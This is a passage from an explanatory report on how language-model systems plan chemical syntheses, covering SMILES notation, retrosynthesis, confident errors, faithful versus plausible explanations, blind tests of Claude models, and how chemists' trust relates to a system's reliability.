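# Explaining Language-Model Decisions in Chemical Synthesis: Trust, Uncertainty and Human Review

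## How does a language model plan a synthesis, and what needs explaining?

Chemical synthesis is the making of a chosen molecule from other substances, usually simpler and cheaper ones, through one or more chemical reactions. Most modern medicines are made this way. Trained chemists have long decided which reactions to run and in what order. Computers have helped since the 1960s, at first with programs that applied rules chemists had written by hand. In the past few years, chemists have also begun to use language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a text, including text that describes molecules. These models now propose ways of making a molecule, evaluate plans found by other software, and send instructions to laboratory robots.

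A chemist who receives a plan from one of these systems wants reasons before deciding whether to spend weeks testing it in the lab. But a model can write a fluent chemical justification for bad plans as well as good ones. How far the chemist can rely on that justification depends on how the system produced the plan, which differs considerably between kinds of system.

### Molecules as text

Chemists move between whiteboard sketches, instrument readouts, database strings and the notation of patents. These all encode the same chemistry, but chemists must become fluent in each one, as Kamber points out in *Making Claude a chemist* (2026). The form best suited to a language model is SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), a notation from 1988 that writes a molecule as one line of characters. Databases such as PubChem use standardised SMILES strings as identifiers. But researchers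 rarely fed SMILES directly to machine-learning models before the mid-2010s, according to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues, 2026).

The simple compound 4-aminophenol, for example, has the SMILES `Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. The `N` is a nitrogen atom. Each lower-case `c` is a carbon atom in an aromatic ring (here, the flat six-carbon ring found in benzene), and the two `1`s mark the carbons that bond to close the ring. The parentheses hold a side branch, in this case an oxygen atom. SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms because software can work them out. In this molecule, the nitrogen carries two and the oxygen carries one. The string therefore describes a ring with an amino group (NH₂) at one end and a hydroxyl group (OH) at the opposite end.

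The notation has quirks that matter when a program reads it as text. The same molecule can be spelled in several ways, and starting from the oxygen gives `Oc1ccc(N)cc1`. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which averaging a model's predictions over several spellings of each compound improved them by at least 10%. This suggests that the choice of spelling had been affecting the answers, even though it has no chemical meaning. The notation also represents rings poorly, because atoms that are close in the molecule can be far apart in the string. The two carbons marked `1` are neighbours in the molecule, but almost the whole string lies between them.

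### One reaction, forwards and backwards

Reaction prediction means naming the product that a given set of starting materials will form. For example, acetic anhydride, `CC(=O)OC(C)=O`, reacts with 4-aminophenol by transferring an acetyl group, `CC(=O)`, to it. The main product is the painkiller paracetamol, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, known in the United States as acetaminophen.

The acetyl group can attach to 4-aminophenol at either the nitrogen or the oxygen. Each has a lone pair, two electrons that are not in a bond. The nitrogen holds its pair less tightly, so it reacts faster with the anhydride and gains the acetyl group. An easy mistake is to put the acetyl group on the oxygen, which gives `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(N)cc1`. This is an isomer of paracetamol, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement.

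The two answers differ only by a swap of one `N` and one `O`. Both are valid SMILES strings for molecules that can exist, so software that checks only for validity passes either one. The molecules have the same mass, so measuring molecular mass alone will not distinguish them. The wrong answer also resembles a known reaction, in which acetic anhydride turns salicylic acid into aspirin by adding an acetyl group to the oxygen attached to the ring. A reader who knows that reaction and does not consider the nitrogen could easily accept the wrong isomer.

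In retrosynthesis, a chemist works backwards from the target molecule to reactants that can be bought. *LLM-Augmented Chemical Synthesis and Design Decision Programs* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a sequence of decisions over a set of molecules, which at first contains only the target. At each step, the planner picks a molecule from the set, applies a reaction in reverse, and replaces the molecule with the reactants that would make it. The process stops when every molecule left can be bought or when the planner reaches its limit on attempts.

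For paracetamol, the set starts as {paracetamol}. Cutting the bond between the nitrogen and the acetyl group changes the set to {4-aminophenol, acetic anhydride}, and planning ends there if the supplier stocks both. If 4-aminophenol is out of stock, another backward reaction can replace it with 4-nitrophenol, because a chemist can convert the nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens) into an amino group. Each reaction is called a step, and the whole sequence from purchasable materials to target is called a route.

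A chemist can run a reaction and see what forms, but working backwards from a product usually gives several defensible answers (acetyl chloride would also deliver the acetyl group), and the possibilities multiply with each step. If each molecule had ten sensible backward reactions, a chain of five would allow 100,000 sequences. No chemist reads that many, so a program has to discard nearly all of them. Explaining a route therefore includes explaining why the program discarded the others.

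### Four kinds of system

The phrase "an AI planned this synthesis" can describe at least four arrangements. The model decides different things in each, so its decision pathway (the computations, intermediate choices and tool calls that led to the proposal) also differs.

**A sequence model trained on reactions** is a specialist model that has learned from recorded reactions, written as SMILES, to translate one side of a reaction into the other. A well-known example is the Molecular Transformer, which Alampara and colleagues list among the models specific to one domain. For retrosynthesis, the model receives the SMILES of the product and writes the SMILES of the precursors one or a few characters at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and software keeps the strings that score best. Each pass yields only one step, so a search algorithm builds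 a route by calling the model repeatedly, mostly on promising branches, until a branch ends in purchasable materials.

Decisions here come from arithmetic and search. The user sees candidate precursors, scores and a diagram of the route, without a written justification. Developers can store the branches that the search abandoned, but the reason the network scored one string above another is hard to recover from its numerical weights. Some single-step models instead choose from a fixed list of reaction templates, which are patterns that specify which bonds change, so users can at least see which pattern the model applied.

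Wang and colleagues built a synthesis planner from a general-purpose language model without retraining it. Their software first looks up known routes to the three molecules most similar to the target and gives the model these routes as examples. The model then drafts complete routes. For each step, it writes the current set of molecules, a short justification under the heading "Rational", the product, the reaction, the reactants and the updated set. It ends with an overall explanation.

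Other software checks whether each draft's molecules are valid and for sale, whether its reactions exist in a database and would work on these molecules, and whether its steps connect. The program ranks the drafts by how hard it would be to make any molecules at the first faulty step that are not for sale, and sends the better drafts back to the model, which repairs them from that step onwards. This repeats until a route passes or the budget runs out.

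So the pathway includes borrowed examples, failed drafts and error messages, none of which appear in the finished route or its justifications. When the model proposes a reaction that is not in the database, the software substitutes the most similar valid reaction. This keeps invented reactions out of the route, but it also means a justification could end up beside a different reaction from the one the model wrote it for.

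More recent models can plan a synthesis with fewer external tools. In *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, David Kamber (2026), a chemist at the AI company Anthropic, reports giving three of its Claude models four targets from unpublished university syntheses. Each model received a picture of the molecule and one prompt, had no access to literature or reaction databases, and could run only local code. The runs took between 26 and 84 minutes and produced complete routes of 10 to 35 steps, with a list of the steps most likely to fail. The three professors who had supplied the targets read the resulting documents, and two of them put the routes at about the level of a beginning graduate student. Anthropic was testing its own models, with one judge per target, though the judges did not know which model had written which document. A reader in their position sees a long, organised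 argument for a route, but can see the computation behind it only as far as the model's written output describes it.

**A model that judges routes found by search software.** Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) divided the work differently in the system now known as Synthegy, described in *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*. Conventional software finds the routes. The language model reads each route alongside a request in plain English, such as to form a particular ring early, then comments on the steps and gives the route a score. They split the work this way because language models of the time analysed chemistry well but often failed to write valid SMILES. That weakness matters less now that general models return complete routes.

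In such a system, the search software chooses which routes to list, and the language model scores them for ranking. The user reads comments only from the language model. These comments may explain a route's score, but they cannot explain why the search software cut a given bond, because the language model played no part in that choice.

An **agent** is a language model running in a loop with tools or laboratory equipment. The model writes a request, a tool carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. ChemCrow and Coscientist were early agents for chemistry. *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes how Molecule.one connected general models from OpenAI and Google to Maria, its platform for directing a robotic laboratory. Molecule.one reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Maria together picked a research area, generated and rated proposals, and ran the experiments.

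An agent's pathway contains its written notes, its tool calls, the replies to those calls and the measurements. Software can store every call and reply, so this arrangement leaves a fuller record than any other. A chemist could confirm from the log that the agent looked up a boiling point before it set a temperature. It is harder to establish whether the boiling point influenced the choice of temperature, because that choice still happened inside the model.

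Real systems mix these designs. Vinaya Sathyanarayana (2025) presents DeepRetro, which combines reaction templates with a language model, checks the validity of the output, and lets chemists intervene through an interactive screen. In a route from such a system, one step may come from a template, another from the language model and a third from a human correction. An explanation that does not record where each step came from will mislead the reader even if all its chemistry is correct.

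### What a chemist wants to know

In the running example, the chemist wants to know why the plan joins the acetyl group to nitrogen rather than oxygen. A good answer compares the two sites. An answer that only describes how acetic anhydride reacts with amines doesn't explain the choice between them.

*Why this order of steps?* Starting from 4-nitrophenol, the plan must convert the nitro group into an amino group before adding the acetyl group. If the steps are swapped, the nitrogen cannot react with the anhydride, so the acetyl group goes to the oxygen, and converting the nitro group afterwards produces the wrong isomer, even though each step is ordinary chemistry on its own. In longer syntheses, order also matters in choosing which ring to build first and when to install protecting groups, which temporarily block reactive sites. Bran and colleagues point out that such early choices constrain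 the rest of the route and that conventional search software handles them badly.

A model's choice of conditions, meaning the solvent, temperature, time and quantities, also needs explaining. Conditions can determine the outcome. For example, with a large excess of acetic anhydride, a second acetyl group can attach to the oxygen of paracetamol. A model may suggest a solvent because the reaction needs it or merely because it appears often in the training data, and a recommendation without an explanation does not show which. The University of York reported in *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026) that tools that learn from the patent literature could make chemistry's long-standing reliance on hazardous solvents harder to break.

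*How sure is the system?* Some systems attach a confidence score to each proposal. The score's usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. When Wang and colleagues used a general model to predict single steps, they had no ready-made probability for each choice, so they sampled the same step many times and used the share of samples that agreed. If seven out of ten samples cut the bond between nitrogen and acetyl, that reaction scores 0.7. This score measures how consistently the model gives an answer, so a wrong answer that it gives often will also score high.

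As evidence for a proposed reaction, chemists look for precedent, a similar reaction that has been published or recorded. Alampara and colleagues note that existing data resources lack documentation of failed experiments. A model can therefore have seen many reports of a reaction working and none of it failing. The paper also notes that much of chemistry rests on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words.

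### Plausible and faithful explanations

An answer to any of these questions can satisfy the chemist and still misdescribe the system. Researchers who study explanations of AI therefore distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output.

Imagine a model that correctly predicts paracetamol, and imagine that it did so by reproducing a pattern: in its training data, whenever acetic anhydride met an amino group on an aromatic ring, the acetyl group ended up on the nitrogen. Two sentences might accompany its answer:

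- Plausible: "The acetyl group goes to the nitrogen because nitrogen's lone pair attacks the anhydride faster than oxygen's does."
- Faithful: "The model placed the acetyl group on the nitrogen because the input matched a frequent training pattern, and it never compared nitrogen with oxygen."

The plausible sentence is true of the molecules but false as an account of this imagined model. If the model had compared the two sites, the same sentence would have been both plausible and faithful, and a reader could not tell the two cases apart from the sentence alone.

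Chemists need to know whether an explanation reflects what went on inside the model when they use it to decide how far to trust the model on the next molecule. They don't need to know this for a single step that an expert can check independently, because if the argument about lone pairs is sound, the step is sound, wherever the argument came from. But if the imagined model is given a compound in which bulky neighbouring groups shield the nitrogen so heavily that the oxygen reacts first, it will still predict the nitrogen product, and it can give the same convincing explanation. A chemist who took the first explanation as evidence that the model compares reactive sites would wrongly expect it to account for the shielding.

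### When a synthesis is high-stakes

A synthesis is high-stakes when testing it is dangerous or expensive, or when an error could go undetected in the experiment and affect other people. A reaction that takes ten minutes and a few drops of solvent doesn't need an elaborate explanation, because running it is quicker than checking one.

Hazard is the most immediate concern, and scale makes it worse. The reaction that forms paracetamol gives off heat, which a small flask loses easily through its walls. A vessel ten times larger in every dimension holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. A reaction that is harmless on a laboratory bench can therefore overheat in a factory, even though the SMILES strings are the same at both scales.

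Losses build up along a synthesis route. If each step of a 30-step synthesis delivers 90% of the possible product, about 4% survives to the end, and a mistake at step 25 wastes everything put into the first 24. A mistake repeated across a large batch of experiments can be just as wasteful. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a project that combined Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The system planned 384 experiments, chemists adjusted the plan, and a robotic laboratory carried it out. The intended reaction failed because two ingredients present in nearly all of the experiments were incompatible, which neither the people nor the system had noticed beforehand. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese report on the same project, planning the batch took 30 minutes, but the laboratory work and analysis took about six days before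 chemists could begin tracing the fault. The project recovered, helped by one experiment that happened to leave out the troublesome ingredient.

The stakes rise again when patients will take the product, because they bear the risk but never see the plan. 4-Aminophenol can damage the kidneys, and pharmacopoeias, the official books of standards for medicines, limit how much of it may remain in paracetamol. The wrong isomer would also be a contaminant, and in water it can break down into 4-aminophenol. A laboratory can detect both in paracetamol by comparing the batch with an authentic sample. No such sample exists for a molecule that nobody has made before, so the chemist has to work out what is in the flask from measurements and the intended route.

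## What do confident errors in synthesis planning look like?

A confident error is a wrong proposal that a model scores highly or states without reservation. How much harm it does depends largely on when somebody notices it. A program can find some errors from the string of characters alone, but others require a chemist to consider the contents of the flask, the rest of the molecule, or the purpose of the plan.

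### From broken strings to the wrong molecule

The easiest errors to catch are invalid structures, strings that describe no possible molecule. If the last character of paracetamol's string, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, is missing, the remaining `1` opens a ring that nothing closes, and chemistry software cannot read the string. The software also rejects `CC(C)(C)(C)C` because the central carbon would have five bonds, and carbon forms four. These checks take a fraction of a second and don't require a chemist.

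A model that accidentally splits a molecule in two can still write a valid SMILES string, because SMILES uses a full stop to separate pieces that are not bonded to each other. Chemists write salts this way (`[Na+].[Cl-]` is table salt).

A valid string can also describe an intact but incorrect molecule. Putting paracetamol's acetyl group on the oxygen, for example, places it at the wrong site. Errors of stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, are harder to see. A carbon with four different groups attached is a stereocentre, and the groups can be arranged around it in two ways that mirror each other like left and right hands. The flavour compound carvone has one stereocentre. The form that smells of spearmint is `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`, and the form that smells of caraway is `CC1=CC[C@@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`. The strings differ by a single `@`. The two forms have the same mass and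 boiling point, so many routine measurements give the same result for both. Each further stereocentre can double the number of possible arrangements, so a molecule with ten can have up to 1,024, and the chemist usually wants only one.

A plan can name all the right molecules and still fail because its conditions are wrong. Students make isoamyl acetate by heating acetic acid and isoamyl alcohol with a little strong acid. The reaction produces water, and water drives it backwards, so a plan that uses water as the solvent will yield hardly any product. A reviewer can't see this error in a route diagram that shows only the molecules.

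Changing the conditions alone can make a reaction more successful. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a project on Chan-Lam coupling, a copper-based reaction that joins two building blocks of drug-like molecules. A side reaction often destroys one of the two, a boronic acid, before they can bond. A language model suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO, which suppressed the side reaction, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2% over two rounds of experiments. In Google's project with Molecule.one, two incompatible ingredients spoiled the first batch of experiments. After the team replaced the one causing the problem and adjusted other conditions, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, UA.News reports.

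A step that works on its own but destroys another part of the molecule is even harder to spot. Lithium aluminium hydride is the standard reagent for turning an ester into an alcohol. Ethyl acetoacetate, `CCOC(=O)CC(C)=O`, contains an ester and also a ketone, which is a carbon double-bonded to oxygen with a carbon on either side. Suppose the plan calls for converting the ester and keeping the ketone. The reagent attacks the ketone too, and faster, so the product has two alcohol groups and no ketone. Chemists usually prevent this by putting a protecting group on the ketone first. If a plan omits the protecting group, the error is easy to miss because any chemist will recognise the reaction. To catch it, the reader has to compare each reagent with every reactive group in the molecule at that point, which takes 240 comparisons for 30 steps and eight groups.

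Finally, every step of a route can be sound and the route can still lead to the wrong molecule. For example, a chemist might ask for vanillin, `COc1cc(C=O)ccc1O`, and receive a good route to isovanillin, `COc1ccc(C=O)cc1O`, in which the hydroxy and methoxy groups have swapped places. Checking the steps one by one will not reveal the mistake, because each step does give the product that the plan names. A program could find it at once by comparing the last molecule of the route with the one requested, but only if it has a correct machine-readable version of the request. If the request was a drawing, a person or another program has to read the drawing correctly first.

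### Why wrong plans read well

A language model first learns by predicting text. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a chunk of a few characters. Training then adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the total

L = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The total is small when the model gave high probability to the text that followed. The formula doesn't measure whether a reaction works, so experimental results affect the total only by influencing what people wrote.

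A serious chemical mistake can change very little of the text. The SMILES strings for the two enantiomers of carvone differ by one character. A paragraph about reducing an ester with lithium aluminium hydride reads much the same whether or not the molecule also contains a ketone, which the reagent would reduce too. Most such paragraphs report a success, so a language model is likely to predict one.

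Alampara and colleagues find that existing data resources lack both failed experiments and examples of the reasoning behind routine laboratory tasks, and they argue that these gaps hold back models' ability to solve problems and plan. The largest open collection of chemistry text has about 75 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 15 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 3 model. Chemists also tend to write up their reasons for a step after it has worked, when little uncertainty remains. A model that learns chemistry from such papers probably also learns their assured tone.

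Models also build on their own output. If a model misreads a drawing and writes down the wrong structure, it continues with text that is likely given that structure. The later steps are then consistent with each other and with the mistake, so the plan has no contradiction for a reader to notice.

Developers train models further after this stage, often by rewarding answers that pass a test or that human raters prefer. This can correct many errors, but it works best where answers are easy to test. Software can check millions of SMILES strings in a day, but nobody can run millions of 30-step syntheses. Raters who only read a plan may reward what looks right. Further training will therefore probably remove invalid structures fairly quickly, and bad conditions or overlooked side reactions more slowly.

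### Reading a molecule and judging it

Some recent measurements fit that expectation, though they come from related tasks. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems based on 117 medicinal chemistry papers and patents. The problems involve reconstructing molecules, explaining experimental results, choosing compounds and predicting their properties. None of them requires a synthesis plan, but a planner that cannot reconstruct its target correctly is unlikely to get the rest of the plan right.

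In one problem, the model must assemble a molecule from a central piece and two attached groups while preserving a ring of 18 atoms. OpenAI ran each model ten times. GPT-6 Astra was right every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were never right. In the answers OpenAI illustrates, Sol drew a ring of 15 atoms and Luna broke the molecule into two pieces. A 15-atom ring is chemically possible, so a validity check alone probably would not flag it.

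Across all the structure tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the available credit at the highest reasoning setting that all the tested models shared. It earned only about half the credit for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical properties. OpenAI points out that these parts of the benchmark have different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap is not a clean comparison of two skills. The 95.4% is also a share of credit, which may differ from the share of molecules the model got right, and the models may have seen some of the published sources in training. Even so, the results suggest that the strongest models are now much better at reading structures than at choosing what to do with them. If planning follows the same pattern, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that software cannot catch by inspecting a string. But even a small error rate per molecule adds up over a long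 route.

### Turning chemistry into a formal plan

In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated at what stage models fail when they have to express a synthesis in a formal language. They used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a problem as a list of permitted actions. For example, one action would allow a planner to replace paracetamol, if it is in the set of molecules, with 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. A conventional program, Fast Downward, then searches for a chain of actions from the target to the permitted starting materials.

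The test evaluated seven language models on 368 multi-step pathways from an existing dataset. Yoo and colleagues supplied the reactions, so the models did not have to propose any. In the direct version, each model received the SMILES strings of the reactants and products and had to write all the PDDL at once. Every model scored 0% because the Fast Downward planner could not find a valid pathway from any of their files.

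The staged version split the work into three smaller tasks: matching short labels such as `molecule0001` to SMILES strings, listing each reaction's reactants and products by label, and writing the PDDL from those lists. When given correct results from the earlier stages, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 produced files that let the planner solve every problem, and about 98.6% of the resulting pathways matched the recorded ones. The other four models still scored zero. Yoo and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 using each model's own earlier outputs instead of the correct ones, and both did just as well.

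The failures in the direct version had little to do with chemistry. Gemini turned pieces of SMILES strings into web-search links. DeepSeek put the strings in quotation marks, which PDDL does not allow, and GPT-5.2 replaced the parentheses with the codes used in web addresses. Telling the models to copy the strings exactly did not solve the problem, and neither did giving them a PDDL-compatible label for every molecule. Some outputs cut labels short, and others replaced several different reactions with the same meaningless one, which turned a molecule into itself.

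Yoo and colleagues conclude from this that the bottleneck is translation between representations, and that models can handle each part of the translation separately. The results support the second claim better than the first. The direct version used long ready-made labels, some over 50 characters, while the staged version used short numbered ones. The shorter labels may account for part of the improvement that Yoo and colleagues credit to the stages. Neither the 0% nor the 100% measures whether a model can plan a synthesis, because Fast Downward did the searching, using reactions that the researchers supplied.

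For someone worried about confident errors, the 0% is also the less troubling result, because a planner that finds no pathway has obviously failed. The paper also measures a less visible kind of error. As the number of reactions grew from 100 to 1,000, GPT-5.2's files always passed the syntax checks, but the share of actions with the correct reactants and products fell from 99% to 83.5%. Something in the test set or the scoring probably accounts for much of this decline, because DeepSeek V3.2 and both Gemini models have the same scores as GPT-5.2, to four decimal places, at most of the sizes tested. Different models are unlikely to make exactly the same number of mistakes that often.

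### Twelve routes from three Claude models

In Anthropic's blind tests of November 2026, three Claude models planned synthesis routes to four unpublished targets without access to the literature. Each model attempted each target once, which gave twelve routes. According to Kamber, the models were Claude Mythos 5.1 and pre-release versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Professor | Target | State of the group's own synthesis | Steps in the models' routes |
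|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Burns, Stanford | GDGT-4, a membrane lipid of single-celled organisms called archaea, with a 68-membered ring and 22 stereocentres | Complete | 29 to 35 |
| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | Triconnarin D, a natural product with six stereocentres | Complete | 27 to 31 |
| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | A two-ring intermediate with five stereocentres in a row | In progress | 10 to 15 |
| Sarah Reisman, Caltech | A four-ring compound rich in oxygen, with ten stereocentres (structure withheld) | Nearly complete | 26 to 29 |

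Because the targets were unpublished, a model probably couldn't recall the answer. Each professor could also compare a proposal with chemistry their group had tried at the bench, including any failed attempts, which are mostly missing from the literature. Anthropic did not edit or select the routes.

Two of the professors, Burns and Newhouse, rated the routes at about the level of a beginning graduate student. Reisman made no such comparison but wrote that the model could be a helpful tool for the kind of work her group does. In the Burns and Reisman tests, parts of several routes matched reactions that the professor's group had used or investigated. This is decent evidence that the models were proposing real chemistry, since they could not have looked it up. A beginning student's level is still modest for a plan that somebody might follow, because a supervisor would expect to correct such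 a student's route before anyone ordered materials.

For Newhouse's and Reisman's targets, the models also kept to reactions with plenty of precedent, so those tests cannot show whether they would find a shorter route by cutting the molecule in a less obvious way. Using familiar reactions should reduce the number of invented ones, but it does less to prevent errors like the lithium aluminium hydride one, where the reaction is familiar and the problem is elsewhere in the molecule.

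In one of the twelve runs, the model wrote its route for the wrong structure. This is the same error as in the vanillin example above, but this test used some of the strongest models available. The models had received each target as an image, so their software had no requested SMILES string to compare with the end of the route. The observed error rate is about 8%, but twelve runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 0.2% to 38%.

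Nobody had tried any of the routes in the laboratory when Anthropic published the results, and WATTBA's *AI bedenkt bouwplannen voor lastige moleculen* (2026), a Dutch news report from the same month, confirms this. The verdicts are therefore expert opinions about plans, and laboratory results could contradict them even where all three professors would have agreed. Only one professor judged each target, so no route received a second opinion. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, although it published the wrong-structure route and the other shortcomings.

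In the Burns and Reisman tests, some of the steps that the professor doubted were on the models' own lists of likely failures. A mistake that the model has flagged is no longer a confident error, and the chemist knows where to look first. But some overlap could easily occur by chance. If a route has 30 steps and the professor doubts six of them, a model that flags five at random will include at least one doubted step about 70% of the time. To judge such a list, one has to count the doubted steps it missed and the sound steps it flagged, and preferably run the reactions. Even a perfect list of risky steps would not have helped with the route to the wrong structure, because the model made that mistake before the first step.

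## Why does an unclear decision pathway undermine trust?

A chemist who has seen a few confident errors from the system will hesitate over its next proposal, even if it is correct. An explanation can reduce that hesitation if it addresses what the chemist is unsure about, but it may resolve one doubt without resolving another.

### Three doubts about one proposal

Suppose an agent proposes making paracetamol by adding an acetyl group to the nitrogen of 4-aminophenol and explains that nitrogen's lone pair reacts faster than oxygen's. A chemist may doubt that the answer is right, wonder how the agent arrived at it, or suspect that the explanation, however sensible, has nothing to do with the agent's choice.

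The chemist can remove the doubt about the answer by running the reaction on a small scale and comparing the product with an authentic sample of paracetamol. If the two match, the proposal was right, however the agent reached it.

The experiment doesn't show her how the agent reached its answer. It might have copied a published procedure, called a reaction-prediction tool, or left the choice to the language model. A log of the tool calls would show which it did. If the language model chose alone, she can learn a little more by asking, for example, about versions of 4-aminophenol with bulkier and bulkier groups around the nitrogen. If the agent never switches its answer to the oxygen, even for molecules that would really react there, it probably isn't comparing the two sites.

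To find out whether the explanation is true, she has to compare it with independent evidence of the pathway, which tests of faithfulness try to supply. A longer explanation would only give her more to check. If the log shows that the agent copied the step from a database and only then wrote the sentence about lone pairs, the sentence is plausible but not faithful.

An answer can also be wrong even when the pathway is clear and the explanation is faithful. An agent might put the acetyl group on the oxygen and truthfully report that it was following the analogy with aspirin. A chemist who reads this will rightly trust the agent less. A clearer pathway is therefore valuable partly because it can reduce trust before anyone orders materials.

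### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account of trust in machines and was written with systems such as autopilots and factory controls in mind. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, how well it does a given task under given conditions. Reliance is an action, such as ordering the starting materials and running the step.

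Trust, reliance and trustworthiness often diverge. A chemist with a deadline may rely on a planner she distrusts. Another may trust a planner but still check every step because the reaction could overheat. A planner may also be trustworthy for attaching acetyl groups to simple amines but not for closing a 68-membered ring, so its trustworthiness can only be judged for a specific task.

Lee and See also sort the grounds for trust into three kinds: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An unclear decision pathway plausibly undermines trust because it hides the process. Knowing the system's purpose doesn't help a chemist much in judging a choice between nitrogen and oxygen, so she has to rely on its past performance and guess whether that will carry over to the molecule in front of her.

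Raising trust is not necessarily the right goal for developers. Suppose a planner is right about 80 of every 100 steps. A chemist who trusts it completely runs all 100 and wastes effort on 20, while one who doesn't trust it at all wastes no effort but loses 80 good steps. Reassuring the second chemist about every step equally would only lead her to run all 100 too. It would help her more to learn which 20 to doubt. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows real differences in what the system can do.

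The level of trust that makes sense also depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a step is right, *B* the benefit if it works and *C* the cost if it fails. Relying on the step pays on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

In a quick test where the loss from failure is a quarter of the gain from success, a step is worth running if its probability of success, *p*, is above 20%. Late in a long route, where the loss might be 19 times the gain, the threshold is 95%. A step with an 80% chance of working is therefore worth running in the first case but not the second, though the system is equally trustworthy in both. High stakes also make it more important to know *p* accurately, since a small error in the estimate can lead to the wrong decision. A clear pathway is one source of information about *p*.

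### A much-repeated claim and its sources

In their survey *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, Tharwani, Kumar and colleagues (2025) write that uncertainty in models' decision pathways undermines users' trust in high-stakes synthesis and makes better explainability frameworks necessary. They treat this as an established problem. They also report hallucinations (fluent but false output) and overconfident yield predictions "in up to 15% of complex synthesis tasks", and call for human-in-the-loop validation, in which a person must check a proposal before anyone carries it out or accepts it.

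The only source cited for the claim about trust is Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, which introduced ChemCrow, a system that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. They rated the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully each system completed the task, and said which answer satisfied them more.

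Chemists can be satisfied with an answer without trusting the system that gave it. The comparison also could not isolate the effect of an unclear pathway, because the two systems proposed different chemistry. A test of that effect would have shown the chemists the same proposals with and without a clear account of where they came from. If anything, the chemists' strong preference for ChemCrow seems to reflect correctness, since it scored higher than the other system on accuracy and completeness but about the same on quality of reasoning.

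The 15% figure has three sources. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the correct answers. It offers a mathematical proof, using results from learning theory, that no language model can learn all such functions. A model that people use as a general problem solver must therefore give some wrong answers. The proof does not give an error rate for synthesis.

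The next source, which the survey lists under the wrong authors, comes closer. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) built ChemBench, a set of 2,788 chemistry questions, and asked some leading models to rate their confidence in answering correctly from 1 to 5. On one small group of questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4's ratings averaged 4 for the six it got wrong, and it gave a 1 to the only one it got right. This is overconfidence in answering set questions, but it doesn't involve predicting yields, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

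The remaining source, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Its chemistry is far from the organic synthesis that the survey covers. Over 17 days, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 targets. It estimated each attempt's yield by X-ray diffraction after the powder had come out of the furnace. The main text describes no forecasts of yield with a stated confidence, so there were none to check against these measurements.

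The A-Lab had a problem that resembles overconfidence. Its software originally reported 40 successes, but when the researchers re-examined the data by hand, they judged the X-ray evidence for four of them (10%) inconclusive. The doubt was about which material had formed, and the four results may still be correct.

So one cited work measured overconfidence in answering questions, and none measured trust or overconfident yield predictions. The survey has other problems. Its text includes a stray line of chatbot output, "Thought for 7 seconds", and one comparison gives commercial models an accuracy above 100%. Some of the AI systems are hard to trace, and the survey cites a 2012 article for a tool it dates to 2025. It doesn't justify citing the 15% figure as a measured error rate.

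An unclear decision pathway may still undermine trust. Wellawatte and Schwaller (2025), in *Human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry using explainable machine learning*, write that experimental chemists are often sceptical of machine-learning predictions, mainly because the models are opaque. Both work at the Swiss university EPFL, in a group that builds such tools for chemists, so they have probably met this scepticism in person. But they offer it as background and cite no survey or interviews. Mirza and colleagues recruited 19 people with expertise in chemistry, but only to answer ChemBench questions for comparison with the models' scores. None of these chemistry papers measured chemists' trust directly.

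### How wording changes what readers believe

Psychologists and computer scientists have measured trust in language models more directly, though with members of the public and with questions outside synthesis.

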